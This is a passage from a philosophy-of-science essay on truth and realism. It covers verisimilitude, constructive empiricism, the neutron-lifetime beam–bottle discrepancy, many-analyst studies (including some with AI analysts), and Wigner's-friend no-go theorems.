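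Structural realism also faces a problem that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised against Russell in 1928. If a theory consists only of the claim that there are relations with a certain pattern, then any large enough collection of things satisfies it, for the same reason that Putnam could reassign words to new objects. A structural realist therefore has to specify which relations the equations describe, such as relations between the strengths of light waves, and so has to say something about what light is like. The view is then a cautious form of ordinary realism, and its claims about relations are true or false by correspondence as much as any others.

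*Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) argues that the pessimistic induction is weak because no known fact about science makes past failures a guide to future ones. Physicists are, however, very unlikely to replace a theory with one that accounts for fewer observations. This gives us confidence only that later theories will keep the observational successes of earlier ones, which most critics of realism also expect.

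### What "approximately true" means

Realists say that good theories are approximately true, and Laudan complained that they could not say what this means. Karl Popper had tried. On the definition he gave in the 1960s, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, B has all of A's false ones, and the two theories do not have exactly the same consequences. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another:

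1. Suppose that A and B are both false and that A is closer. Being false, A has some false consequence, f, and by the definition B has it too.
2. If A has a true consequence, t, that B lacks, then A also implies "f and t", which is false and which B does not imply. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which the definition forbids.
3. If instead B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks, then B also implies "if f, then g", which counts as true because f is false. A does not imply it, because A implies f and would then imply g as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which the definition also forbids.

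On Popper's definition, Newton's theory cannot be closer to the truth than Ptolemy's if both are strictly false. Laudan considered a looser definition, on which a theory is approximately true if it has many more true consequences than false ones. He pointed out that such a theory could still have failed every test so far, since scientists might have tested only its false consequences.

*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* more modestly gives each measurable claim a score between 0 and 1, based on how close the claimed value is to the value the evidence supports. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to the claims that matter more for the problem in hand. The paper acknowledges that there is no single correct way to choose the weights, and the choice can greatly change a theory's score. Drude's theory, for example, scores fairly well if only the conductivity ratio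 counts, but badly if the speed and heat capacity of electrons count too. The scores measure only success in testable matters, so a high score for Fresnel's optics would not show that anything like the ether exists.

Musgrave thinks nobody needs to measure a theory's distance from the truth. On his account, "John is six feet tall" is approximately true if "John is six feet tall, give or take an inch" is simply true. This proposal uses only the ordinary notion of truth, and it is the best one for numerical claims, such as those about the neutron's lifetime. It helps less with the ether, because "there is an ether, give or take a little" makes no sense. Here the realist has to find a weaker claim that is simply true, such as that light consists of waves that reinforce one another when they arrive in step.

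### Van Fraassen's alternative

Bas van Fraassen accepts that theories are literally true or false, and he does not redefine truth, but he denies that science has to aim at it. According to his constructive empiricism, set out in 1980, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. To accept a theory is to believe only that it is empirically adequate. A thing is observable if a person in the right place could perceive it unaided. Jupiter's moons are observable, since an astronaut could go and see them, but electrons are not.

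A constructive empiricist may therefore agree with Russell that the neutron sentence is true if and only if free neutrons live less than 880 seconds on average. They use the sentence in calculations and expect detectors to behave accordingly, but need not believe it. Anyone with good enough evidence may believe the Austen sentence, however, because somebody could have watched her write. So a person can reject scientific realism and still accept the correspondence theory of truth, and even the view that truth can go beyond all possible evidence.

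Van Fraassen answers the no-miracles argument by comparing science to natural selection. Scientists drop theories that fail, so we should expect the ones they keep to be successful. Jarrett Leplin replied that this explains why scientists *have* successful theories, not why any particular theory succeeds. Similarly, an orchestra's auditions explain why all its members play well, but not how any of them is able to. Surviving old tests also does not by itself explain a theory's success in a new kind of test, which is the success realists most need explained.

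Van Fraassen can refuse to look for anything further, and Perrin's book shows how he might do it. Perrin pointed out that the thirteen equations for Avogadro's number can be combined to eliminate the number, leaving twelve equations that connect observable things directly. For example, one can use the light of a furnace to calculate how fast microscopic grains spread through water, without mentioning molecules. A constructive empiricist can believe those twelve equations and stop there. Perrin thought this would be like cutting the roots of a plant, because nobody could have found the equations without the idea of molecules.

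That is true but not decisive, since scientists can find an idea indispensable without believing it. The better objection is that the twelve equations are themselves surprising, because without molecules nothing explains why furnaces and grains in water should be related.

### Can a coherence theorist use the argument?

A coherence theorist can accept that there are molecules. Coherence theorists value beliefs that connect other beliefs, and the belief in molecules connects beliefs about gases, furnaces and radium that would otherwise have little to do with one another. They can also say that the measurements agree because there are molecules, since that is a belief about molecules and not about truth.

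Coherence theorists face a problem if they also say that the theory succeeded because it was *true*. On their view, this means that it succeeded because it cohered with a certain set of beliefs. In 1818, Poisson's beliefs about light cohered well with one another and implied that there would be no bright spot. The spot appeared because of what light does at the edge of a disc, and nobody's beliefs influenced it. If coherence theorists appeal instead to the beliefs we hold today, they reverse the order of explanation, since we believe that light behaves like a wave partly because experiments like Arago's succeeded.

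A coherence theorist can avoid this by agreeing with the deflationist that waves and molecules fully explain a theory's success, without any appeal to truth. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it must give up the idea that a theory's truth explains its success. It also raises Thagard's question of why truth should be a relation among beliefs when what explains success is in the world.

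### A test with the later history covered up

The historical side of the dispute depends on how often theories that are badly wrong about unobservable things make successful novel predictions. Laudan's ratio of six to one was a guess, and it covered success of every kind. Historians could do better by sampling theories that made successful novel predictions. Scholars who had seen only the science of the period would mark the claims each prediction required, and others would then check which claims later science kept. Selective realism would gain strong support if the marked claims survived much more often than the rest. It would be in doubt if claims like the existence of the ether were often marked and later abandoned.

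P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argue that nobody can draw a fair sample, because no complete record exists of the theories scientists have considered. Nyström answers that a rough range may be enough. A larger problem is that survival is a sign of truth only if present theories are mostly right, which Stanford doubts. Still, a high survival rate would show that scientists rarely think of alternatives that overturn the working parts of a theory, whereas Stanford's argument requires that they often do.

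No survey could change van Fraassen's mind, because he can expect claims about electrons to survive for ever without believing them. He and the realist disagree about the fourth step of the argument, that it is reasonable to believe the best available explanation. Van Fraassen accepts such inferences about mice, which people can see unaided, but not about electrons. To refute him, a realist would have to show that this distinction is arbitrary. Perrin hoped that atoms would one day be as easy to observe as microbes, but on van Fraassen's definition microbes are unobservable too, because people see them only through microscopes. If there is no good reason to trust spectacles but not microscopes, then it is arbitrary to believe in mice and not in microbes.

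## When methods or observers give different answers

Perrin's thirteen methods made a strong case for molecules because their results agreed. When careful methods disagree, a relativist can say that each result is true for the people who use that method. The neutron sentence is a good test of this idea because, for about twenty years, one way of timing neutrons has supported the sentence and another has contradicted it.

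### Counting survivors and counting protons

A free neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, a particle that almost always escapes detection. Physicists who use the bottle method store neutrons that move slowly enough for walls or magnets to hold them, and count how many are left after different times. In the UCNtau experiment, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New measurement of free neutron lifetime achieves world-record precision* (2025) describes, the bottle is an open tub lined with magnets. Gravity keeps the neutrons from rising over the rim, and a detector comes down into the tub to count them. Suppose that it finds 10,000 neutrons after a short wait, and 3,202 in an identical batch that waits a thousand seconds longer. The average lifetime is then

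*1,000 ÷ ln(10,000 ÷ 3,202) ≈ 878 seconds*

If neutrons lived for 888 seconds on average, 3,243 would be left. The dispute is therefore over about 41 neutrons in 10,000.

Physicists who use the beam method send slow neutrons through a trap and count the decays. *Detection of Molecular Hydrogen in a Proton Trap* (Caylor, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes the trap at NIST, the US standards institute. Electrodes at both ends of the trap and a strong magnet around it hold the protons that the decays produce. The physicists open the trap at intervals to count the protons, while a monitor behind it measures the flow of neutrons. If 8,780 neutrons are in the trap at any moment and ten of them decay each second, the average lifetime is 8,780 ÷ 10 = 878 seconds.

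The latest figures are:

| What physicists count | Average lifetime in seconds |
|---|---|
| Surviving neutrons (average of eight bottle experiments) | 878.3 ± 0.4 |
| Protons from a beam | 888.0 ± 2.0 |
| Electrons from a beam | 877.2, with an uncertainty of about 4 |
| Helium left from the early universe | 873.0 ± 6.3 |

The bottle average comes from *n MEAN LIFE*, a listing by the Particle Data Group, which compiles particle physics measurements. Musedinovic, Blokland and colleagues (2024) report the most precise bottle result, UCNtau's 877.82 seconds with an error of about 0.3 seconds, in *Measurement of the Free Neutron Lifetime in a Magneto-Gravitational Trap*. Bottle and proton-count results differ by nearly ten seconds, more than four times the combined uncertainty. If the experimenters have estimated their errors correctly, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000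 tries.

The gap has not closed. *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (CERN Courier, 2026) reports that representatives of every neutron-lifetime experiment now running met in Switzerland in September 2025 to discuss it. *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, 2026) still called it an open anomaly in November 2026. But the newer evidence favours the bottle measurements. In *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (2024), Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues counted electrons instead of protons at a Japanese accelerator and obtained the third figure in the table. They measured 870.9 seconds with older equipment and higher gas pressure, and 884.8 seconds with newer equipment and lower pressure. The difference is larger than they expected, and they do not know why.

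The helium figure comes from *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026). In the first minutes after the Big Bang, nearly all the neutrons that had not yet decayed ended up in helium, so the amount of helium depends on how long neutrons live. This calculation uses neither a trap nor a beam, but it assumes that physicists' theory of those minutes is right.

### Why physicists look for a mistake

An undetected loss of protons would explain the gap. If the physicists at the beam missed one proton in a hundred, they would count 9.9 decays a second instead of ten and calculate a lifetime of 887 seconds. Leftover hydrogen gas could cause such a loss, because a trapped proton can take an electron from a hydrogen molecule and escape as a neutral atom, leaving the charged molecule in the trap. Caylor and colleagues observed this in their apparatus but concluded that it was unlikely to have affected NIST's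 published lifetime significantly.

Alternatively, about one neutron in a hundred may decay into something no detector registers. Both methods would then be right. The bottle would give the neutron's total lifetime, and the beam would give the lifetime neutrons would have if ordinary decay were the only kind. These two lifetimes would be similar to Bridgman's two kinds of speed. The neutron sentence would be true, because it is about how long neutrons last, not what they turn into.

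The electron count makes this less likely. An invisible decay would produce no electron either, so physicists who count electrons should also find about 888 seconds. Some physicists suggested instead that the strong magnets in beam experiments turn a few neutrons into "mirror neutrons", which ordinary instruments cannot detect. Dumé (2026) reports in *No show again for mirror neutrons* that a search in Switzerland has again found none. Others suggested that newly freed neutrons carry extra energy for a while and decay at a different rate. Silagadze calculates that in the standard version of this idea, the early universe would have made far too much helium.

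Each of these explanations involves either a fault in one of the measurements or a physical difference between the things measured. None allows the same neutrons to have an average lifetime of both 878 and 888 seconds. Unlike strict operationalists, physicists would say there are two quantities only if they could find a physical difference between them.

This practice is not enough to establish realism, because a coherence theorist also refuses to accept contradictory readings and can treat the search for a mistake as a rule of inquiry. The results of following that rule are better evidence for realism. In 2005, a group led by the Russian physicist Anatoli Serebrov published a bottle result of 878.5 seconds, which according to NIST was about eight seconds below the accepted average. Judged by physicists' shared beliefs, the neutron sentence was therefore false then and is probably true today.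 A theory that bases truth on present beliefs implies that the truth about neutrons changed in between, whereas the physicists concluded that some of the earlier measurements must have been wrong.

The Particle Data Group's 2025 listing shows one bottle measurement of the neutron's lifetime falling from 885.4 seconds to 881.6 and then to 880.2 as the experimenters improved their corrections. A second fell from 887.6 to 882.5. A realist will say that the corrections brought these figures closer to the neutron's actual lifetime. A sceptic can answer that physicists may look for mistakes only until they reach the figure they expect.

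Fuwa and colleagues guarded against this by changing the gas density in their calculation by a random amount of up to 10%. They removed the change only after settling on their method of analysis. Until then, their result could have been off by more than 80 seconds, so they could not steer it towards 878. The final result's agreement with the bottle experiments suggests that both kinds of experiment respond to something that physicists do not control. This counts against the view that each method has its own truth, but not against Peirce, who expected methods to converge.

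Even the bottle experiments leave some doubt about the neutron sentence. Four of the eight experiments in the Particle Data Group's 2025 listing gave figures slightly above 880 seconds. The eight results also differ by more than their stated errors can explain, so the group multiplied the uncertainty of the average by 1.8.

### Twenty-nine teams and one set of football records

Researchers can also disagree when they analyze the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to do so, meaning one unlikely to appear by chance, and nine did not. Their estimates of the odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference,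 ran from 0.89 to 2.93.

Larger studies followed. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported that 73 teams had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 said that the data could not test it. Albert Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test the same hypotheses about financial markets. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that this took roughly 27 years of working time. The teams' estimates became more similar after the teams received comments on their work.

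Each of these studies used a single dataset, which might have been unusually difficult to analyse. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Balazs Aczel and colleagues had at least five researchers re-analyse the data behind each of 100 published findings. Only about a third of the new analyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion, 24% showed no clear effect, and 2% pointed the other way. Analysts therefore disagreed much more often about an effect's size than about its direction.

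Researchers have begun to use AI systems as analysts, which makes such studies much cheaper. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI analysts that re-analysed published papers, looking for choices that might change the results. They identified 55 affected findings, but 41 of these were found by only one analyst. Experts closely examined five of the cases that one system had flagged. In two, the new analysis was probably harder to defend than the original, and the other three only slightly qualified the published conclusions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* gives a less reassuring result for ten papers, because a separate check had rated every analysis that overturned a conclusion as valid.

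### Did the teams answer the same question?

Some of these disagreements are only apparent. Suppose that defenders get 20 red cards per 1,000 matches and other players get 10, whatever their skin tone, and that dark-skinned players are more often defenders:

| Players | Share who are defenders | Red cards per 1,000 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned | 60% | 16 |
| Light-skinned | 40% | 14 |

A team that compares all the players finds that dark-skinned players get about 14% more red cards, while a team that compares defenders with defenders finds no difference. Both are right, because the first asks who gets more red cards and the second asks whether players in the same position get different numbers. Silberzahn's teams made many such choices, including whether to account for a player's position.

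A difference in caution can also look like a contradiction. Two teams may get nearly the same estimate, but one calls its result significant and the other, with a wider margin of error, calls its result inconclusive. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported a similar case, in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans. The teams often disagreed about whether the scans supported a hypothesis, although their underlying maps of brain activity were mostly similar.

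But some disagreements remain even when everyone has the same question. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told AI analysts in advance exactly which quantity to estimate, and used another AI system to discard analyses with clear faults. The remaining estimates varied widely, and separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. If two estimates of one quantity differ, at most one of them is exactly right.

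In these studies, a "valid" analysis is one that a competent researcher could defend with the information available. Validity in this sense can justify an answer without making it true, so a relativist can't infer from several valid analyses that several answers are true. The relativist has a better case where the question is vague. "Immigration reduces support for social policies" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the policies, the countries and the length of time. Different teams may make it precise in different ways, but each precise version is true or false regardless of which team chose it.

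Many of these versions are about causes. The statement that a player's skin tone caused a red card means that the referee would not have shown the card if the player's skin tone had been different. No record of a match contains that fact. As with the novel that Jane Austen might have finished, a correspondence theorist has to explain what makes such a statement true. The answer may be the referee's dispositions.

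### What new data can add

Even if all 29 teams had agreed, they could have been wrong, because the football records they all used might have been unusual. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that estimates from one dataset are not independent. If the sample is misleading, the average of a hundred analyses will be misleading too. Perrin's results were better evidence because most of them came from different experiments.

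Researchers address this problem through replication, which means repeating a study with new data. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. The originals had reported significant results in 97% of cases, but the replications did in only 36%. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a larger effort across several fields, in which the findings of about half of 164 papers held up.

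When a replication fails, researchers do not conclude that the finding was true in one laboratory and false in another. Each laboratory may have described its own sample correctly, but the published claim is usually more general, and someone has drawn a wrong conclusion about it from at least one of the samples. The exception is when people have changed between the studies. An advertisement that persuaded students in 2010 may not persuade them now, and the two results are compatible once each claim includes a date.

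Replication also shows why agreement about the analysis does not guarantee truth. If every competent analyst draws the same conclusion from a misleading sample, the conclusion meets the method's standards but is still false. New data can reveal the error because they depend on what people do, which the analysts do not choose.

### Wigner and his friend

In the cases so far, everyone could agree about what the instruments had shown. A thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961 puts even this in doubt. Wigner's friend works in a sealed laboratory and measures a particle, and the result can be "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the particle is in a *superposition* of the two, a state in which quantum theory gives each result a probability of one half. The friend sees a definite result, say "up".

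Wigner stands outside and applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory, including his friend. He describes it by the state

*(particle up, friend sees up + particle down, friend sees down) ÷ √2*

which contains both results. This is more than ignorance on Wigner's part. In principle he could perform a measurement on the whole laboratory that always gives "yes" if it is in this combined state, but gives "yes" only half the time if it is in either of the two definite states. Quantum theory, applied to the laboratory, predicts "yes" every time. Nobody can do this with a human friend, because it would require control over practically every atom in the room.

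The thought experiment alone does not show that the friend's result is relative. Perhaps the friend saw "up" and Wigner's state merely leaves this out. In 2020, Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues published a theorem that makes the conflict much sharper. *Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios* (2026) presents it with two friends, Alice and Bob, in separate laboratories. Each measures one particle from a pair whose results are strongly correlated. Ursula waits outside Alice's laboratory and Wigner outside Bob's. Each of them then freely chooses between two actions:

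- to open the laboratory and ask the friend for the result;
- to reverse everything that has happened inside, which restores the particle and erases the friend's memory, and then measure the particle in a different way.

The theorem concerns an assumption called Local Friendliness, which has two parts. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) states them precisely. Absoluteness of Observed Events means that an observed event is a single event, "not relative to anything or anyone". Local Agency means that a free choice is correlated only with events that it could affect by signals no faster than light. (Bong and colleagues split this second part into two assumptions, one about influences at a distance and one about the freedom of the choices.)

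Write each result as +1 or −1, with a for Alice's result, b for Bob's, and u and w for what Ursula and Wigner find if they reverse the laboratories. The argument then runs:

1. Take the rounds in which both laboratories go into reverse. By Absoluteness, a, b, u and w all have definite values in each of these rounds, although the reversal erases a and b.
2. In each round, ab + aw + ub − uw = a(b + w) + u(b − w). Since b and w are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total is therefore 2 or −2.
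3. So the average of this total cannot be more than 2.
4. By Local Agency, Ursula's choice makes no difference to a or w, and Wigner's makes no difference to b or u. The averages of ab, aw and ub are therefore the same as in rounds in which someone opens a laboratory and asks.
5. So if researchers measure each of the four averages in the appropriate rounds and combine them as in step 2, they should get at most 2.
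6. Quantum theory predicts that they can get 2√2, or about 2.83.

At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false if quantum theory gives the right predictions for laboratories with observers in them. John Bell had derived similar limits in 1964 from stronger assumptions. According to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), the two sets of limits are the same when each outside observer has two choices, but with three, Local Friendliness allows some correlations that Bell's assumptions forbid.

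This bears directly on the Austen sentence because Alice's result in a reversed round is a past observation that has left no trace. A realist would normally say there is still a fact about what she saw, and step 1 of the argument uses this claim. But the two cases differ greatly. When someone burns a page, the smoke, ash and light carry away some effects of what was on it, even if nobody could ever read them, whereas a perfect reversal leaves nothing anywhere that depends on the result.

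### A photon as the friend

Bong and colleagues tested their limits with pairs of photons. A crystal sent each photon along one of two paths according to its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. The path therefore served as the friend's memory. To "ask the friend", the physicists detected which path the photon had taken. To reverse the friend's measurement, they recombined the paths and measured the polarisation in another direction. The correlations exceeded the limits, as quantum theory predicts.

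Few people would call a photon's path an observer, since it perceives nothing and forms no lasting record. Someone who thinks observation requires a mind, or at least a stable record, can say that no observed event occurred until the photons reached the detectors, in which case the result doesn't count against absoluteness. The experiment confirms a prediction about photons that most physicists already accepted, and shows that the test can work in principle.

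*Limits of Absoluteness of Observed Events in Timelike Scenarios* (2025) discusses the objection that the theorem may only bring out a contradiction already in its set-up. A result that really happened should leave the laboratory different, so absoluteness may be incompatible with perfect reversal. David Bohm's 1952 hidden-variable theory seems to answer this objection. In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions and Alice gets a single result, yet the reversal works exactly as quantum theory predicts. The theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory, because that theory violates Local Agency.

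### What kind of fact is Alice's result?

The main interpretations of quantum theory agree about the 2.83 but disagree about Alice:

| Interpretation | Did Alice get a single result? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Relational quantum mechanics | Yes, relative to Alice | Absoluteness |
| QBism | Yes, as her own experience | Absoluteness |
| Many-worlds | No, each result occurs in a different branch | Absoluteness |
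| Bohm's hidden variables | Yes | Local Agency |

Carlo Rovelli, who proposed relational quantum mechanics in 1996, compares results to velocities. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the station, and it makes no sense to ask for the passenger's velocity apart from everything else. Similarly, "up" may be a fact relative to Alice when there is no fact yet relative to Ursula. This raises the question of why people agree when they compare notes. In 2022 Emily Adlam and Rovelli added the principle that if Ursula opens the laboratory and checks Alice's record, she will find Alice's result. That secures agreement, but it also seems to make "relative to Alice, the result was up" simply true, for Ursula as much as for Alice.

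QBists hold that a quantum state expresses one person's expectations. Wigner's combined state guides his own bets and does not describe the laboratory, so it cannot contradict what his friend sees. The drawback is that results are personal. Cavalcanti (2020), in *The view from a Wigner bubble*, explains that if we reject Absoluteness, the events the friend observes are not events for Wigner at all. We cannot even place both people's events in a single space and time. This is much more radical than saying that Wigner doesn't know what his friend saw.

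In the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett in 1957, the measurement splits the world into branches, and a different copy of Alice sees each result. "Alice saw up" is then incomplete until someone specifies the branch, just as "it is raining" is incomplete until someone specifies the place. The state of the whole universe is not relative to any observer. The main difficulty is explaining what a probability of one half means if both results are certain to occur.

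Bohm's theory keeps the ordinary view of Alice's result, but it allows a choice in one laboratory to instantly affect particles in the other, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. A hidden-variable theorist can instead give up the assumption that the choices are free, and suppose that some earlier cause coordinates the particles with whatever Ursula and Wigner will decide. That would undermine experiments in general, because scientists rely on choosing what to test independently of what they are testing.

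None of these interpretations makes truth relative to a method in the sense that matters for the neutron or Galileo's telescope. In relational quantum mechanics, a result is relative to a physical system, which need not have any beliefs or standards of evidence. QBism comes closest, because results belong to a person's experience, but that person cannot choose the result. The sentence about the neutron also holds under all four interpretations. The average lifetime of neutrons is the same whoever measures it, and the records in an ordinary laboratory affect so much of their surroundings that nobody could reverse them.

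### An argument against a single objective world

In *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026), John DeBrota and Christian List divide the usual scientific picture of reality into three theses: there is only one world, its facts form a coherent whole, and those facts are not relative to anything. They draw a broader conclusion, arguing that, under certain assumptions, both quantum theory and consciousness conflict with the combination of all three.

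DeBrota and List's example from consciousness is List looking at a beige computer screen. "I am seeing a beige computer screen" holds from List's point of view but not from that of a reader looking at something else. If there are first-person facts like this, they cannot all hold without qualification in one coherent world. DeBrota and List describe three possible responses. First-person facts may hold only relative to a subject, reality may consist of fragments that do not form a coherent whole, or each subject may have a world of their own.

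Most philosophers would reject the starting point and say that List's sentence only expresses, in the first person, the ordinary fact that Christian List is seeing a beige screen, which anyone can accept. A fuller sentence removed the contradiction between Bridgman's two speeds in the same way. DeBrota and List answer that the fuller sentence leaves out a real fact, that I am the one seeing the screen. This is a serious disagreement, but it concerns consciousness and no experiment bears on it.

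The move is less successful in the quantum case. "Alice saw up" already names the person and can include the time, yet people still dispute whether it is simply true. The argument against a single objective world is stronger here, although Bohm's theory shows that people can still resist it. Even if DeBrota and List are right, truth may depend on facts and not on methods. A correspondence theorist could accept facts that hold only relative to a system or a subject, and say that a statement is true if it matches facts of the right kind.

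### Tests still to come

New neutron experiments could narrow down the explanations. The target uncertainty is one second for NIST's current beam experiment (Hoogerheide, Caylor and colleagues, 2021, *Progress on the BL2 beam measurement of the neutron lifetime*) and 0.1 seconds for the next version of UCNtau. NIST's neutron source restarted in 2026 after a long closure (Feder, 2026, *NIST neutron source restarts after prolonged closure*). If a new proton count gives about 878 seconds, there was probably a mistake in the old ones. If protons continue to give 888 and electrons give 878, one of the counts is wrong, because each ordinary decay produces one proton and one electron. If both counts give 888 while the bottles stay at 878, either neutrons are leaking from the bottles or some of them decay invisibly.

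When analysts disagree, researchers could create artificial data with a known effect and see which teams find it. This would show which methods tend to go wrong, at least for data of that kind. To learn whether a claim about real people is true, researchers would still need an agreed, precise question and new data.

The best test of Local Friendliness would use a friend whom more people would accept as an observer. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* describes a proposal to use a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer that could reverse its thoughts. If the correlations stayed within the limit, quantum theory would be wrong about such observers, and Absoluteness could still be true. If they exceeded it, at least one of the assumptions would be false, but the experiment could not show which. People who doubt that a computer program observes anything could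 dismiss the result, as they now dismiss results that rely on a photon as the observer.
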